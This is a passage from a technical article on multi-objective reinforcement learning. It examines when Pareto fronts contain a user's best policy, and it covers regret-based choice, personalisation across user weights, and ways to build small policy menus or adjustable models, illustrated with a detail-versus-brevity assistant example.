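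The DUS contains Y only because X and Y have identical distributions on each objective taken alone. If X's outcome of (2, 4) becomes (2.1, 4), X distributionally dominates Y and the DUS drops Y. The product user still prefers Y, which is worth 9.33 to them, compared with 8.27 for X. So the DUS can also omit a user's best policy, even when utility rises strictly with every score.

Some papers state the guarantee too broadly. Hayes and colleagues prove their main result for two objectives under the same condition on the cross-derivative, but then present the test on F as valid for every increasing utility function. Rodriguez-Soto concludes, under an assumption about which outcomes are achievable, that the DUS contains a best policy for every continuous and strictly increasing utility function. The adjusted version of X and Y is a counterexample to both claims.

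A stricter definition of dominance solves the problem. In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues count one policy as dominating another only if their distributions differ and no user with a non-decreasing utility function would get less from the first than from the second. They prove that a policy is undominated in this sense if it is best for some strictly increasing utility function or lies on the Pareto front. The result covers the product user whenever scores are positive.

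An equivalent test is whether each outcome of the worse policy can be paired with an equally likely outcome of the better one that is at least as high on every objective. X has no outcome that can be paired with Y's (4, 4), so Y stays on the menu. But this relation is harder to satisfy, so it removes fewer policies, and the menu is at least as large as the DUS.

Training a policy for an ESR user also takes an extra step when rewards build up over many steps, because ordinary reinforcement learning relies on sums and the utility of the total is not the sum of the utilities of the steps. Cai and colleagues give the policy the totals so far as input, and reward each step by how much it changes the utility of those totals. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the utility of the final totals, apart from a constant, so a standard algorithm can maximise it. To build a menu, they generate varied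 increasing utility functions and train a policy for each. The menu is a sample of the undominated policies and may not include a particular user's best policy.

### When no policy is best

A menu can't contain a user's best policy if no best policy exists. The previous section described a user under SER whose utility jumps at zero and who can always find a slightly better policy. Rodriguez-Soto shows that a user under ESR can also have no best policy. In the example, the system earns either (1, 0) or (0, 1000) at each step, and each step counts a tenth as much as the one before. The user's utility is the sum of the two totals if both are positive, and slightly below zero otherwise.

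The system therefore has to take the (1, 0) at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. Taking it only at the first step gives a utility of 112.1, only at the second 1,011.2, and only at the third 1,101.1. Waiting forever gives a utility below zero. Utility rises strictly with both scores throughout this example, so a strictly increasing utility function does not by itself guarantee that a best policy exists.

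Continuity rules out such jumps. Under SER, it was enough to guarantee a best policy from any given starting state. Rodriguez-Soto extends this result to ESR, but has to assume that stationary policies, which ignore the past, can produce any total that other policies can. The paper states this assumption as a conjecture.

The extended theorem is also wrong that the best policy can always be stationary. Suppose each step earns (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on the action, each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and the user's utility is the lower of the two totals. The totals always add up to 10, and a suitable fixed sequence of actions splits them evenly, which guarantees a utility of 5. A stationary policy either repeats one action forever, which gives 0, or chooses at random, which sometimes splits the totals unevenly and so averages less than 5. To guarantee 5, the system has to keep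 track of the time or the rewards so far.

ESR users can also change their minds partway through, even with one objective. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the system collects 10 points and then chooses between a certain 19 and an even chance of 30 or 10. The user's utility rises steeply between 10 and 20 points. Counting from the start, the user prefers the gamble, since a total of 40 or 20 has an average utility of 300 and a certain total of 29 has a utility of 290. After the first step, a user who counts only future points prefers the certain 19, which has a utility of 181, to the gamble, which averages 155. Rodriguez-Soto's guarantee of a policy that is best at every stage is therefore narrower under ESR than under SER, and covers only utility functions that are weighted sums, with or without an added constant.

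### Strict priorities

Some preferences, such as lexicographic ones, cannot be represented by any utility function. A user with lexicographic preferences ranks policies on the most important objective and considers the next one only to break a tie. A builder might want to prioritize safety over performance in this way.

Suppose a user of an assistant compares policies on detail and uses brevity only to break ties, and any pair of average scores from 0 to 10 is possible. This user prefers (10, 0) to (9.9, 10), but a weighted sum with 0.9 on detail gives them 9 and 9.91. Raising the weight to 0.999 ranks this pair correctly but wrongly ranks (9.999, 10) above (10, 0). A weight of 1 ignores brevity, so it can't break ties.

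More complicated functions fail too, as the economist Gérard Debreu proved. At each level of detail, the function would need different values for the least and the most brevity, and the ranges between those values could not overlap for different levels. Each range would therefore contain a fraction that no other range contained. But there are more levels of detail between 0 and 10 than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

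Lexicographic users who judge policies by their averages can still find their best policy on the Pareto front. Any policy that dominated their best one would be better on the first objective where the two differed, so they would have ranked it higher. The detail-first user picks A. If the builder adds the (1, 10) policy from the first section, a brevity-first user picks it over B, and it also has the highest weighted sum when detail has a weight of 0.01. A weighted sum can therefore identify the right policy in a given set without reproducing the user's whole ranking.

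Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility function quasi-representative if it has the same best policies as the user's preferences. One exists whenever the user can rank every pair of options consistently and has a best policy in each state. This result doesn't help find the best policies, because the proof builds the function by giving positive values to the best outcomes and zero to everything else, which requires knowing the best policies already.

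### Users who want only so much

The front's guarantee also holds only if a higher score never makes the user worse off. Under SER, a user who needs a detail score of 6 and is indifferent to anything above it still meets this condition.

The builder deleted the padded policy, (6, 2), because C dominates it. But a student who learns by repetition may want padded answers. More brevity makes answers worse for this student, so even the modest claim that users lose nothing when the builder discards dominated policies is false.

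The Chebyshev rule can represent such a user if it measures each score's distance from a target in either direction, instead of its shortfall from the ideal. With equal weights and a target of (6, 2), the largest weighted distance is 0 for the padded policy, 0.75 for U, 2 for A and C, and 4 for B. Rodriguez-Soto describes this function as increasing, but that is true only if no policy can exceed the target on any objective, and several policies here can. The best policy left after the deletion is U, which has more detail and less repetition than the student wanted.

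A builder who knows the target can fix this by changing the objectives. If the scores measure closeness to the desired detail and length, higher scores are better again, and the padded policy ranks first. But the new scores suit only users with that target. If users could have any target, every policy is best for a user whose target it matches exactly, so the builder can't safely discard any policy.

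## Weights that are fixed and weights that are drawn at random

Users whose preferences are a weighted sum avoid the difficulties of the previous section, and A, B and C include the best policy for every such user. The builder still has to decide which of the three to give a particular user, and that depends on what is unknown. A user may have a fixed w that the builder knows nothing about. Or w may vary between users with known frequencies, in which case the choice also depends on whether the system learns a user's w before it answers, halfway through a task, or never. The same four policies lead to different choices in each situation, and in one of them the best plan begins with a step that the Pareto front rules out.

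### A fixed weight and no probabilities

Suppose a user has a fixed w between 0 and 1, and the builder has no reason to think any value more likely than another. Averaging over w requires probabilities, so the builder needs a different standard. A common one is worst-case regret, the most the user could lose by getting a given policy instead of their best one, over all values of w that remain possible. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) recommend the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, known as the minimax-regret policy. They credit the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it but did not endorse it.

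| Policy | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 0.5 | Regret at w = 1 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| U | 7 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 7 |

C is the minimax-regret policy. Whatever w turns out to be, no other policy would have given the user more than 4 extra points.

To find a policy's highest regret, the builder only has to check the two extreme weights. As w rises from 0 to 1, each policy's utility follows a straight line. The best available utility is the highest of these lines at each point, so it falls from 10 to 6, stays level, and rises back to 10. Regret is this curve minus the line for the policy in use. The curve bends upwards, and subtracting a straight line doesn't change that, so regret is always highest at one end. With more objectives, the extremes are the users who care about only one objective, so ten objectives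 need ten checks.

At one end, a user with w = 1 could have had a detail score of 10, so their regret is the policy's shortfall in detail. At the other, a user with w = 0 has regret equal to the shortfall in brevity. Worst-case regret is therefore the larger of the two shortfalls from the ideal point (10, 10), which makes minimax regret the same as the Chebyshev rule with equal weights. Mixing policies doesn't help here, because no mixture scores above 6 on both objectives. Minimax regret also shares the Chebyshev rule's weakness with ties. A new policy that scored (6, 8) would dominate C, but its worst-case regret would also be 4.

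Regan and Boutilier address a harder version of the problem, in which they know only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. The extremes are then all the combinations of bounds, and 20 unknown rewards produce more than a million. So they build up a short list of combinations. They find the best policy against the rewards on the list, search for the rewards under which that policy has the most regret, and add those to the list. They repeat this until the search finds no rewards that give the policy more regret than those on the list do, which means the policy is optimal. In their experiments this took few rounds, although each round could be slow. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same definition to a finite list of possible environments, which may differ in how they respond to actions as well as in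 their rewards.

Most earlier work on uncertain decision problems instead used maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case utility. Regan and Boutilier argue that it is too conservative. Suppose the builder learns that w is at least 0.5. Maximin chooses C, which is always worth 6, because A might be worth only 5. Minimax regret chooses A, because A is never more than 1 point worse than the best policy, while C is 4 points worse if w is 1.

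Regret is awkward in its own way because it depends on the other options. Suppose B becomes unavailable. The best policy for a user with w = 0 is then C, and the worst-case regrets become 6 for A, 4 for C and 3 for U. The builder should now switch from C to U, even though B was not the policy in use and no user with a weighted sum ranks U first. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) makes this dependence explicit by defining regret relative to a menu, which can differ from the options on offer. If the builder keeps comparing with all four policies, C remains the choice after B is gone.

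For the same reason, a guarantee about regret can fail when a new policy becomes available. A builder who knows that w is between 0.4 and 0.6 can offer C with no regret. If an engineer then develops a policy that scores (9, 4), a user with w = 0.6 would get 7 from it, so C would have a regret of 1 for that user. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses this point to argue for learning the weights themselves, because a good estimate of them stays useful when the options change.

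### Random weights that the system never sees

Now let w vary between users, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The system learns nothing about an individual user's w, so it has to use one policy for everyone.

A policy with scores d for detail and b for brevity gives a user who puts weight w on detail a utility of w·d + (1 − w)·b. Because d and b are the same for all users, the average utility is E[w]·d + (1 − E[w])·b, where E[w] is the mean weight. The mean is 0.5 here, so the average utility is 5 for A and B, 5.25 for U and 6 for C, which makes C the best choice.

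The four averages depend only on the mean of the distribution, so they are the same whether every user has w = 0.5 or half have w = 0 and half have w = 1. The whole population can therefore be treated as a single user with fixed weights, and the menu claim applies to that imaginary user. But the policy with the best average can still give some users nothing. If 30% of users have w = 0 and 70% have w = 1, the mean is 0.7 and A is best with an average of 7. The 30% get nothing from A, while C would give every user 6.

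Hayes and colleagues describe the same equivalence from the opposite direction, following a 1980 paper by White and Kim. When choosing a policy, a user with a fixed w of 0.7 is equivalent to one who cares about a single "true" objective, which is detail with probability 0.7 and brevity with probability 0.3. This makes the problem partially observable, meaning that the system can't see everything relevant about its situation, so researchers can use the theorems and algorithms for such problems. Hayes and colleagues stress that the system never receives evidence about which objective is the true one. If it did, the equivalence would no longer hold.

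The mean-weight result needs three conditions. First, utility must be linear in whatever differs between users. It needn't be linear in the scores. If users value w·d² + (1 − w)·b², for example, only the mean of w matters. But the condition fails when users differ in how much detail they strictly require, with utility as in the previous section (0 for a failure, otherwise 1 plus brevity). Suppose half of them need a detail score of at least 5 and half need at least 9. A user with the average requirement, 7, does best with U. Across this population, however, U's average utility is only 2, while C's is 3.5 because C suits the less demanding half so well.

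Second, the users' utilities must be on the same scale. Suppose half the users have w = 0.2 and half have w = 0.8, so the mean is 0.5. If the second group's utilities are three times as large, that group counts three times as much in the average. The effective weight on detail becomes (0.2 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.65, and A overtakes C. Whether the second group should count for more depends on whether it has more at stake or just gives more extreme ratings.

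*From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences of scale also distort training. A common training method judges each attempt by how far its reward is from the average in a group of attempts. Suppose one user usually gives ratings around 8 and another around 4, and the algorithm compares both with a pooled average of 6. It then treats a 7 from the first user as good and a 5 from the second as bad, although the 7 is low for the first user and the 5 is high for the second. Zhang and colleagues instead calibrate the comparison with a running mean and spread of each user's past rewards. This corrects for generous and harsh raters, but it would also shrink the influence of a user whose stakes really are higher.

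Third, a user's weight must be unrelated to the scores they get. Suppose C's average of (6, 6) comes from two kinds of answer, (9, 3) for technical questions and (3, 9) for casual ones, in equal numbers. If the people with technical questions have w = 0.9 and the others have w = 0.1, everyone gets 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4. The formula gives 6 because it uses only the average scores and the average weight.

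### Random weights that the system sees before it acts

A system that is given each user's w before it answers can arrange such a match on purpose. Users below 0.4 get B, users above 0.6 get A, and the rest get C. The 40% of users who get B have an average w of 0.2, so B is worth 8 to them on average. A is also worth 8 on average to the 40% who get it. The remaining 20% get 6 from C. The average utility is 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.6, compared with 6 when everyone gets C.

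The gain of 1.6 is an instance of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least as high as its value at the average input. Let f(w) be the utility of the best policy at w. Its graph falls from 10 to 6 and rises again, and this upward bend makes f convex. The best single policy yields f(E[w]) = f(0.5) = 6, while personal service yields E[f(w)] = 7.6. The maximum of any number of linear functions is convex, so the inequality holds for any number of policies and objectives.

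Two recent papers prove this inequality for personalised language models, both for choices between two options. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a game. In each round, the player picks one of two responses, then a randomly chosen user turns up, and the player wins if the user prefers that response. The best strategy is to pick the more popular response. If the player can meet the user before choosing, the expected winnings stay the same or rise.

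Zhang and colleagues state the result as a theorem about an AI agent. Their example is a one-day trip to Tokyo, which one traveller wants to spend in museums and another on anime. If z is the probability that a given user prefers the museum plan, the gain from knowing each user's z is E|z − ½| − |E[z] − ½|. If half the users have z = 0.9 and half have z = 0.2, the better single plan pleases 55% of them on average, while matching plans to users pleases 85%, a gain of 30 percentage points.

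Zhang and colleagues conclude that personalisation becomes more necessary as preferences become more diverse. Their formula supports this only if different options are best for different users. If half the users have z = 0.6 and half have z = 0.9, their preferences differ considerably, but they all lean towards the first plan, so the gain is zero. Likewise, if every user of the assistant had a w between 0.4 and 0.6, they would all want C, and there would be no benefit in learning their weights.

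The inequality is a special case of the fact that free, accurate information never makes the best choice worse on average. Buckingham, Rojas Gonzalez and Branke (2023), in *Knowledge Gradient for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Decoupled Evaluations*, use it to prove that one more measurement of an unknown objective never has a negative expected value. They aim to find a small set of options that maximises the expected utility of a random decision maker who chooses from it. This expected utility can also serve as a benchmark for menus.

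Paria, Kandasamy and Póczos (2018), in *A Flexible Framework for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization using Random Scalarizations*, measure the same thing as a loss. Their Bayes regret is the average amount that users lose by having to choose from a given set instead of everything available. It is 1.6 for a set that contains only C, and zero for A, B and C together. They explain that they don't maximise average utility with one option, as in the case where the system never sees w, because a single point can maximise that average and would give no information about the rest of the front.

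An adjustable model, which takes w as an input, can in principle achieve the full 7.6. Lee and colleagues define the usual training goal for such a model as its average utility over a chosen distribution of weights. If a model could perform optimally at every weight, training would lead to the same result under any distribution that covers all the weights. Real models can't do this, and a fixed distribution leaves them under-trained on the difficult weights. Lee and colleagues therefore train for the worst case over a family of distributions.

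Their worst case is based on utility rather than regret, though. Even if the assistant gave every user their best policy, the users in the middle would have the lowest utility, 6, so an adversary that looks for low utility would keep choosing them. But their regret would be zero, which means no other policy would serve them better. The same adversary would pass over a user with w = 1 who was wrongly given U, because that user's utility would be 7.5, even though their regret would be 2.5.

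### When the system draws the weights itself

Suppose a builder has no information about individual users but wants the system to reflect the whole population. For each user, the system draws a weight uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and follows the policy that is best for that weight. This selects A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%, and all three policies are on the Pareto front.

The lottery's average detail score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2, and its average brevity score is the same. C scores 6 on both, so it dominates the lottery. Because the two averages are equal, a user with any w expects 5.2 from the lottery, compared with 6 from C. This is true even for someone who cares only about brevity and might get B from the lottery.

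So choosing only Pareto-optimal policies doesn't guarantee that the overall behaviour is Pareto-optimal. If the system can mix policies freely, a mixture is Pareto-optimal exactly when a single set of positive weights makes every policy in it best. This follows from Qiu and colleagues' theorem that the Pareto-optimal policies are those that are best for some set of positive weights, because a mixture is best for given weights only if every policy in it is also best for them.

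Mixtures of A and C pass this test at w = 0.6, and mixtures of B and C pass it at w = 0.4. A and B are never both best at the same w, because they tie only at w = 0.5, where C beats both. Any mixture that uses both A and B is therefore dominated. For example, using A for 90% of requests and B for 10% gives (9, 1), which is lower in both values than the (9.2, 1.2) from using A for 80% and C for 20%.

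This lottery closely resembles random dictatorship, a rule from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. Under random dictatorship, the group picks one member at random and adopts that member's favourite option. If a large group with evenly spread weights chose a shared assistant this way, each member would expect about 5.2, and they would all have been better off agreeing on C beforehand.

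An advantage of random dictatorship is that nobody gains by lying. If the group instead averages everyone's stated weights and the average is just under 0.6, a member with w = 0.7 can claim w = 1 and change the choice from C to A. Under random dictatorship, a member's statement counts only if the group draws that member, and a lie could then leave that member with the wrong policy. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, random dictatorships, with equal or unequal chances, are the only rules based on rankings that never reward a lie and never select an option that everyone ranks below another. In this example, random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie but lowers the result from 6 to 5.2.

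Choosing at random is easier to defend when no compromise is available. Barreto and colleagues imagine a subjective question with two possible responses, one preferred by 51% of users and the other by 49%. Always giving the more popular response leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. Giving each response in proportion to the share of users who prefer it, an aim related to what some researchers call distributional pluralism, leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. This pleases 50.02% of users on average instead of 51%, but neither approach is better for both groups. Barreto and colleagues reject both and argue for finding out who is asking.

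Drawing weights at random is also a sensible way to build a menu of options. Paria and colleagues draw new weights at each step of a search, from a distribution that reflects which trade-offs the practitioner cares about, and then test the option that looks best for those weights. A chemist can use this to find a range of potent drugs without testing ones too toxic to use. The random weights determine which drug the search tests next, but the chemist still chooses which drug to use. Random weights are a problem only when they determine which option a user gets.

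The lottery and the fully personalised system look identical in average scores:

| System | Average detail | Average brevity | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for everyone | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best policy for each user | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Policy drawn at random | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Both systems use A, B and C equally often, so their average scores on each objective are identical. The difference of 2.4 comes entirely from who gets which policy. C dominates both systems on these averages, so a builder who monitored only detail and brevity might replace a perfect personalised system with C and take the higher averages as proof of an improvement, even though average utility fell from 7.6 to 6.

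A third system, between these two, personalises using estimates of w that are often wrong. Suppose it receives a user's true w with probability q and otherwise an unrelated random number, with no way to tell which. If it treats every estimate as correct, its average utility is 7.6q + 5.2(1 − q). This is higher than the utility of C, which involves no personalisation, only when q is above one third.

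A system can do better if it accounts for how unreliable its readings are. It can apply the mean-weight result to each user separately, using the average w among users with the same reading. When q is one third, users with a reading of 0.7 have an average w of only about 0.57, so the system should choose C for them. It should choose A only for readings above 0.8 and B only for readings below 0.2. Its average utility is then 6.13, slightly higher than if it gave everyone C.

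### Weights revealed during a task

Sometimes the weights become known only after the system has started. Suppose a user asks the assistant to prepare for a meeting. The user will need either a full report, where only detail matters, or a one-line answer, where only brevity matters. Both are equally likely, and the user will find out partway through the work which one they need.

The assistant can commit to A, B or C at once, or it can spend the first step organising its sources so that it can produce either version later. Organising first lowers the quality slightly, and the later choice is between (9, 0) and (0, 9).

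Organising the sources first looks like a mistake, because no fixed plan that begins that way is on the Pareto front. Organising and then writing the full report scores (9, 0), which A dominates with (10, 0). B dominates organising and then writing the one-liner. Tossing a fair coin between the two after organising averages (4.5, 4.5), which C dominates. If the coin is biased, some mixture of A and B dominates the plan. A builder who kept only the front would therefore delete the option to organise.

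But the assistant can organise the sources and wait to hear what the user needs before committing to a plan. The user then gets 9 either way, whereas C gives 6, and A and B average 5. If the user had known their needs at the start, the assistant could have delivered 10, so the delay lowers the score by only 1 point.

Random and fixed weights stop being equivalent when the true objective can be learned in time to act on it. If the system never learns it, this user is equivalent to one with a fixed w of 0.5, for whom organising the sources is worth 4.5. If the objective is learned in time, the same step is worth 9. If the user finds out in time only with probability r, and the assistant otherwise has to guess, organising yields 9r + 4.5(1 − r), which is better than C when r is above one third. The user may also care about both objectives. If w is uniform between 0 and 1 and is revealed after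 the first step, organising averages 6.75.

Keeping options open also reduces worst-case regret when w has no probabilities attached. The assistant organises its sources, learns w, and picks the better version, which gives the user 9w or 9(1 − w), whichever is larger. The regret is 1 at both extremes and peaks at 1.5 when w = 0.5, compared with a worst case of 4 for C. Checking only the extremes would have missed this peak, because that shortcut relied on the policy's utility being linear in w, and the utility of a plan that reacts to w is not.

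The economist David Kreps published the classic analysis of this kind of choice in 1979, under the name "preference for flexibility". He studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone sure of their future tastes should value a menu as much as its best item, but someone unsure may prefer a menu of two items to either item alone. The user here should prefer the larger menu, because a menu containing only (9, 0) or only (0, 9) is worth 4.5 to them on average, while a menu with both is worth 9.

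Kreps showed that such preferences can be explained by uncertainty about future tastes if they meet two conditions. First, adding items to a menu must never make it worse. Second, if adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them after the menu has grown must bring no benefit either. A person whose preferences meet both conditions chooses among menus as if they had a list of possible future tastes, scored each menu by its best item under each taste, and added up the scores.

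Reinforcement learning research on weights that change has mostly addressed a different need, which is to react quickly. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains a network that takes the current weights as an input and estimates each action's value on every objective. When the weights change, the network can reuse what it learned for earlier ones. The paper reports that, of the methods tested, only this one handled both rare, abrupt changes and regular ones well. Hayes and colleagues recommend learning a set of policies in advance and switching between them.

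Switching between policies works when the weights change between tasks. If they change during a task, a set of policies that are each best for some fixed w may lack the right first step. In the meeting example, organising the sources is not the best move for any fixed weight. It loses to B at w = 0, to C at w = 0.5 and to A at w = 1. A system that optimises only for its current weights will never organise its sources, however quickly it can adapt afterwards, so it has to plan for the weights changing.

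Hayes and colleagues' own example of military purchasing shows how much this can matter. A truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years, and governments and their priorities change in the meantime. Switching orders midway brings financial penalties, retraining costs and a period with unbalanced forces. A purchasing plan that is slightly worse under every fixed set of priorities could still be the best if it makes switching less expensive and disruptive.

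### Scoring each type of user separately

The front excluded the best plan in the meeting example because it was computed from only fixed plans and from scores averaged across users with different needs. Correcting both problems restores the guarantee.

First, let a plan say what the system will do for each weight that might come to light. Then score each plan separately for each type of user. In the meeting example, each type cares about only one objective, so two scores are enough:

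| Plan | Score for a user who needs detail | Score for a user who needs brevity | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Commit to B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Commit to C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Commit to U | 7.5 | 3 | 5.25 |
| Organise, then write the full report | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Organise, then write what the user needs | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The plan that reacts to the user is now on the front along with A and B, and it dominates C and U. If a best plan exists, the front of these separate scores contains one, whatever the probabilities of the types. The proof is the same as for a single user, because a plan that gives every type of user at least as much as another plan does also has at least as high an average.

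Separate scores also show how personalisation differs from the lottery. Under the personalised system, users who get A average (10, 0) and users who get B average (0, 10). Under the lottery, both groups average (5.2, 5.2). C, which gives every group (6, 6), still dominates the lottery but no longer dominates the personalised system.

With two objectives and 100 types of user, each plan now has 200 scores, and a plan that is worse for 99 types but slightly better for the hundredth stays on the front. The builder can again rely on the front to contain the best plan, but they can discard far fewer of the others.

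## Covering many trade-offs with a few policies or one adjustable model

Three policies are enough to give every user of the assistant the best policy for their weights, which yields an average utility of 7.6. Real systems can have far more trade-offs, and each new policy requires another training run. A builder can instead train a few policies and give each user the one that fits best, or train one adjustable model that takes the weights as an input. Either way, some users may not get their best policy, so the builder needs a way to measure how much utility they lose.

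### Measuring a set of policies

The expected utility metric is the average of users' utilities over a distribution of weights, assuming each user gets the best policy in the set for their weights. With w uniform between 0 and 1, the best single policy is C, with an average of 6, but the best pair is A and B, with an average of 7.5. Starting with C and adding one more policy gives an average of at most 6.8. Adding C to A and B raises the average only to 7.6, because C helps only the middle fifth of users, by at most 1 point.

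Maximum utility loss extends the previous section's worst-case regret from one policy to a set. It is the largest regret that any user could have after choosing the best policy for them from the set. For C alone it is still 4, but for A and B together it is 1, which occurs at w = 0.5.

Hypervolume measures a set of policies without using weights. The evaluator picks a reference point with low scores on every objective. With two objectives, the reference point and each policy's scores are opposite corners of a rectangle. The hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, with overlaps counted once.

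| Set | Expected utility, w uniform | Maximum utility loss | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 4 | 49 | 256 |
| A and B | 7.5 | 1 | 21 | 300 |
| A and C | 6.8 | 4 | 53 | 296 |
| C and U | 6.25 | 4 | 55 | 275.5 |
| A, B and C | 7.6 | 0 | 57 | 336 |
| All four | 7.6 | 0 | 61.5 | 340.5 |

Expected utility gives little importance to rare users. Suppose 2% of users have w = 0 and everyone else wants C. Adding B to C raises the average by only 0.08, although each of the 2% gains 4 points. Maximum utility loss, by contrast, ignores how many users lose. The pair A and B scores 1 whether nobody has w = 0.5 or everybody does. Calculating maximum utility loss also requires knowing the best achievable utility at every weight. Nobody knows this for a large language model, so the evaluator has to compare with the best policy anyone has trained.

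Hypervolume gives credit for policies that no user with a weighted sum wants, so adding U to the other three raises it. It also depends on the reference point. With a reference point of (−1, −1), C alone has more than twice the hypervolume of A and B together, but with (−10, −10) the pair has more. For each objective, Lee and colleagues take the lowest score that any compared method gets and subtract a tenth of the range. For the four policies here, that rule gives (−1, −1). If the comparison also included a method that scored −8 on both objectives, the reference point would move to (−9.8, −9.8), and A and B together would rank above C. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report a hypervolume result only if its direction is the same for four combinations of reference point and normalisation.

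An adjustable model can also fail by giving the right policies to the wrong users. Suppose a model reverses the weights, so users who want brevity get A and users who want detail get B. It still produces A, B and C, so its hypervolume doesn't change, but its average utility falls from 7.6 to 2.8. Both Lee and colleagues and Bonin and colleagues therefore also calculate average utility from what the model does at each requested weight.

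### How few policies are enough

A portfolio is a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every criterion in some family. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit on how many policies such a portfolio needs when the criteria are p-means, which combine the results for several groups of people into one number. The p-mean is the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0, and the worst-off group's result at p = −∞. A portfolio is α-approximate if, for every p up to 1, one of its policies achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible p-mean.

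If all rewards are positive, the number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the highest possible reward divided by the lowest and α is the required quality. The formula doesn't include the number of groups. If κ is 100, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the ratio from about 7 to about 44.

The algorithm starts at a p so low that the p-mean nearly equals the worst-off group's result, and finds the best policy there. It then searches for a higher p up to which this policy is still good enough, finds the best policy at that p, and repeats until it reaches p = 1. Because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises, the algorithm can check a whole interval with one comparison. If the policy's value at the bottom is at least α times the best value at the top, the policy is good enough everywhere in between.

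Kim and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In a disaster simulation, 12 groups of neighbourhoods compete for aid. In a health programme run by the Indian charity ARMMAN, staff choose which mothers get a personal call as well as automated messages. In a grid-world simulation, a taxi driver divides time between four routes. The table shows what fraction of the best value each portfolio achieves at its worst p.

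| Portfolio size | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| Largest tested | 1.000 (5 policies) | 1.000 (7 policies) | 0.99 (10 policies) |

In the disaster problem, five policies picked at random achieved only 0.627. Picking five values of p at random and using the best policy for each achieved 0.889, so most of the benefit came from optimising for members of the family, and spacing the values carefully added the rest. However, the algorithm solved 62 optimisation problems to find its five policies, while a rule that solved only five achieved 0.921. In all three problems, the algorithm chose from a fixed pool of already trained policies, so a score of 1.000 means as good as the best in the pool, and better policies may exist outside it.

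The result also doesn't carry over to users with different weights. Suppose the assistant serves one group that cares only about detail and another that cares only about brevity. C gives each group 6, and no other policy gives the two groups a higher average. For p up to 1, a p-mean is never higher than the average, so C is best for every such p. A portfolio containing only C is therefore perfect by Kim and colleagues' standard, although each group would get 4 more points from its own favourite.

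### Choosing which weights to train

Training a policy at each of several evenly spaced weights can produce a poor menu for linear users. In *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues planned paths for a simple simulated vehicle, trading path length against passenger discomfort. Evenly spaced weights produced several nearly identical paths and left a large gap in the front.

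The same thing happens with the assistant. Training at w = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 produces B, B, A and A, so two of the four runs are redundant and none produces C. Equal steps in the weights don't produce equal steps in the scores, because one policy can stay the best over a wide range of weights until a small further change makes a very different policy the best.

Botros and colleagues instead add the weight that the current set serves worst. For the assistant, this works as follows:

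1. Train at w = 0 and w = 1, which gives B and A.
2. Find the weight between them with the most possible regret. The regret from using B starts at zero at w = 0 and can only grow as w rises. The regret from using A can only grow as w falls from 1. The worst-served weight is therefore the one at which A and B are equally good, w = 0.5.
3. Train there. The result is C, which is worth 6, while A and B are worth 5.
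4. Repeat the search on both sides of C. B and C are equally good at 0.4, and A and C at 0.6. Training at these weights finds nothing worth more than 6, which the set already provides, so no linear user has anything left to gain.

This takes five runs and ends with a proof that the menu is complete. For harder problems, Botros and colleagues bound the remaining regret. If the builder knows how common each weight is, another version of the method uses expected regret.

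The proof relies on a solver that always finds the best policy for a given weight, or at least comes within a known factor of it. Training a language model doesn't guarantee either. If the run at w = 0.5 got stuck on a policy worth 5, the builder would wrongly conclude that A and B were enough.

### Training one model on sampled weights

An adjustable model replaces the whole menu with one network. Training usually repeats these steps many times:

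1. Draw weights at random, such as 80% detail and 20% brevity.
2. Give the model these weights along with a request.
3. Score its answer on each objective and combine the scores using the same weights.
4. Adjust the model so that, given those weights, it becomes more likely to produce answers with a high combined score.

After enough training, the model should also behave sensibly at weights it wasn't trained on. But it uses the same parameters for every weight, so improving the model for one user can make it worse for another. The distribution in the first step determines how much each kind of user counts.

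Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) developed an earlier method of this kind, envelope Q-learning, in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*. One of their examples is a virtual assistant whose users may want either informative or brief conversations. Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. Like the network for changing weights in the previous section, their network takes the weights as an input and estimates the reward for each objective separately.

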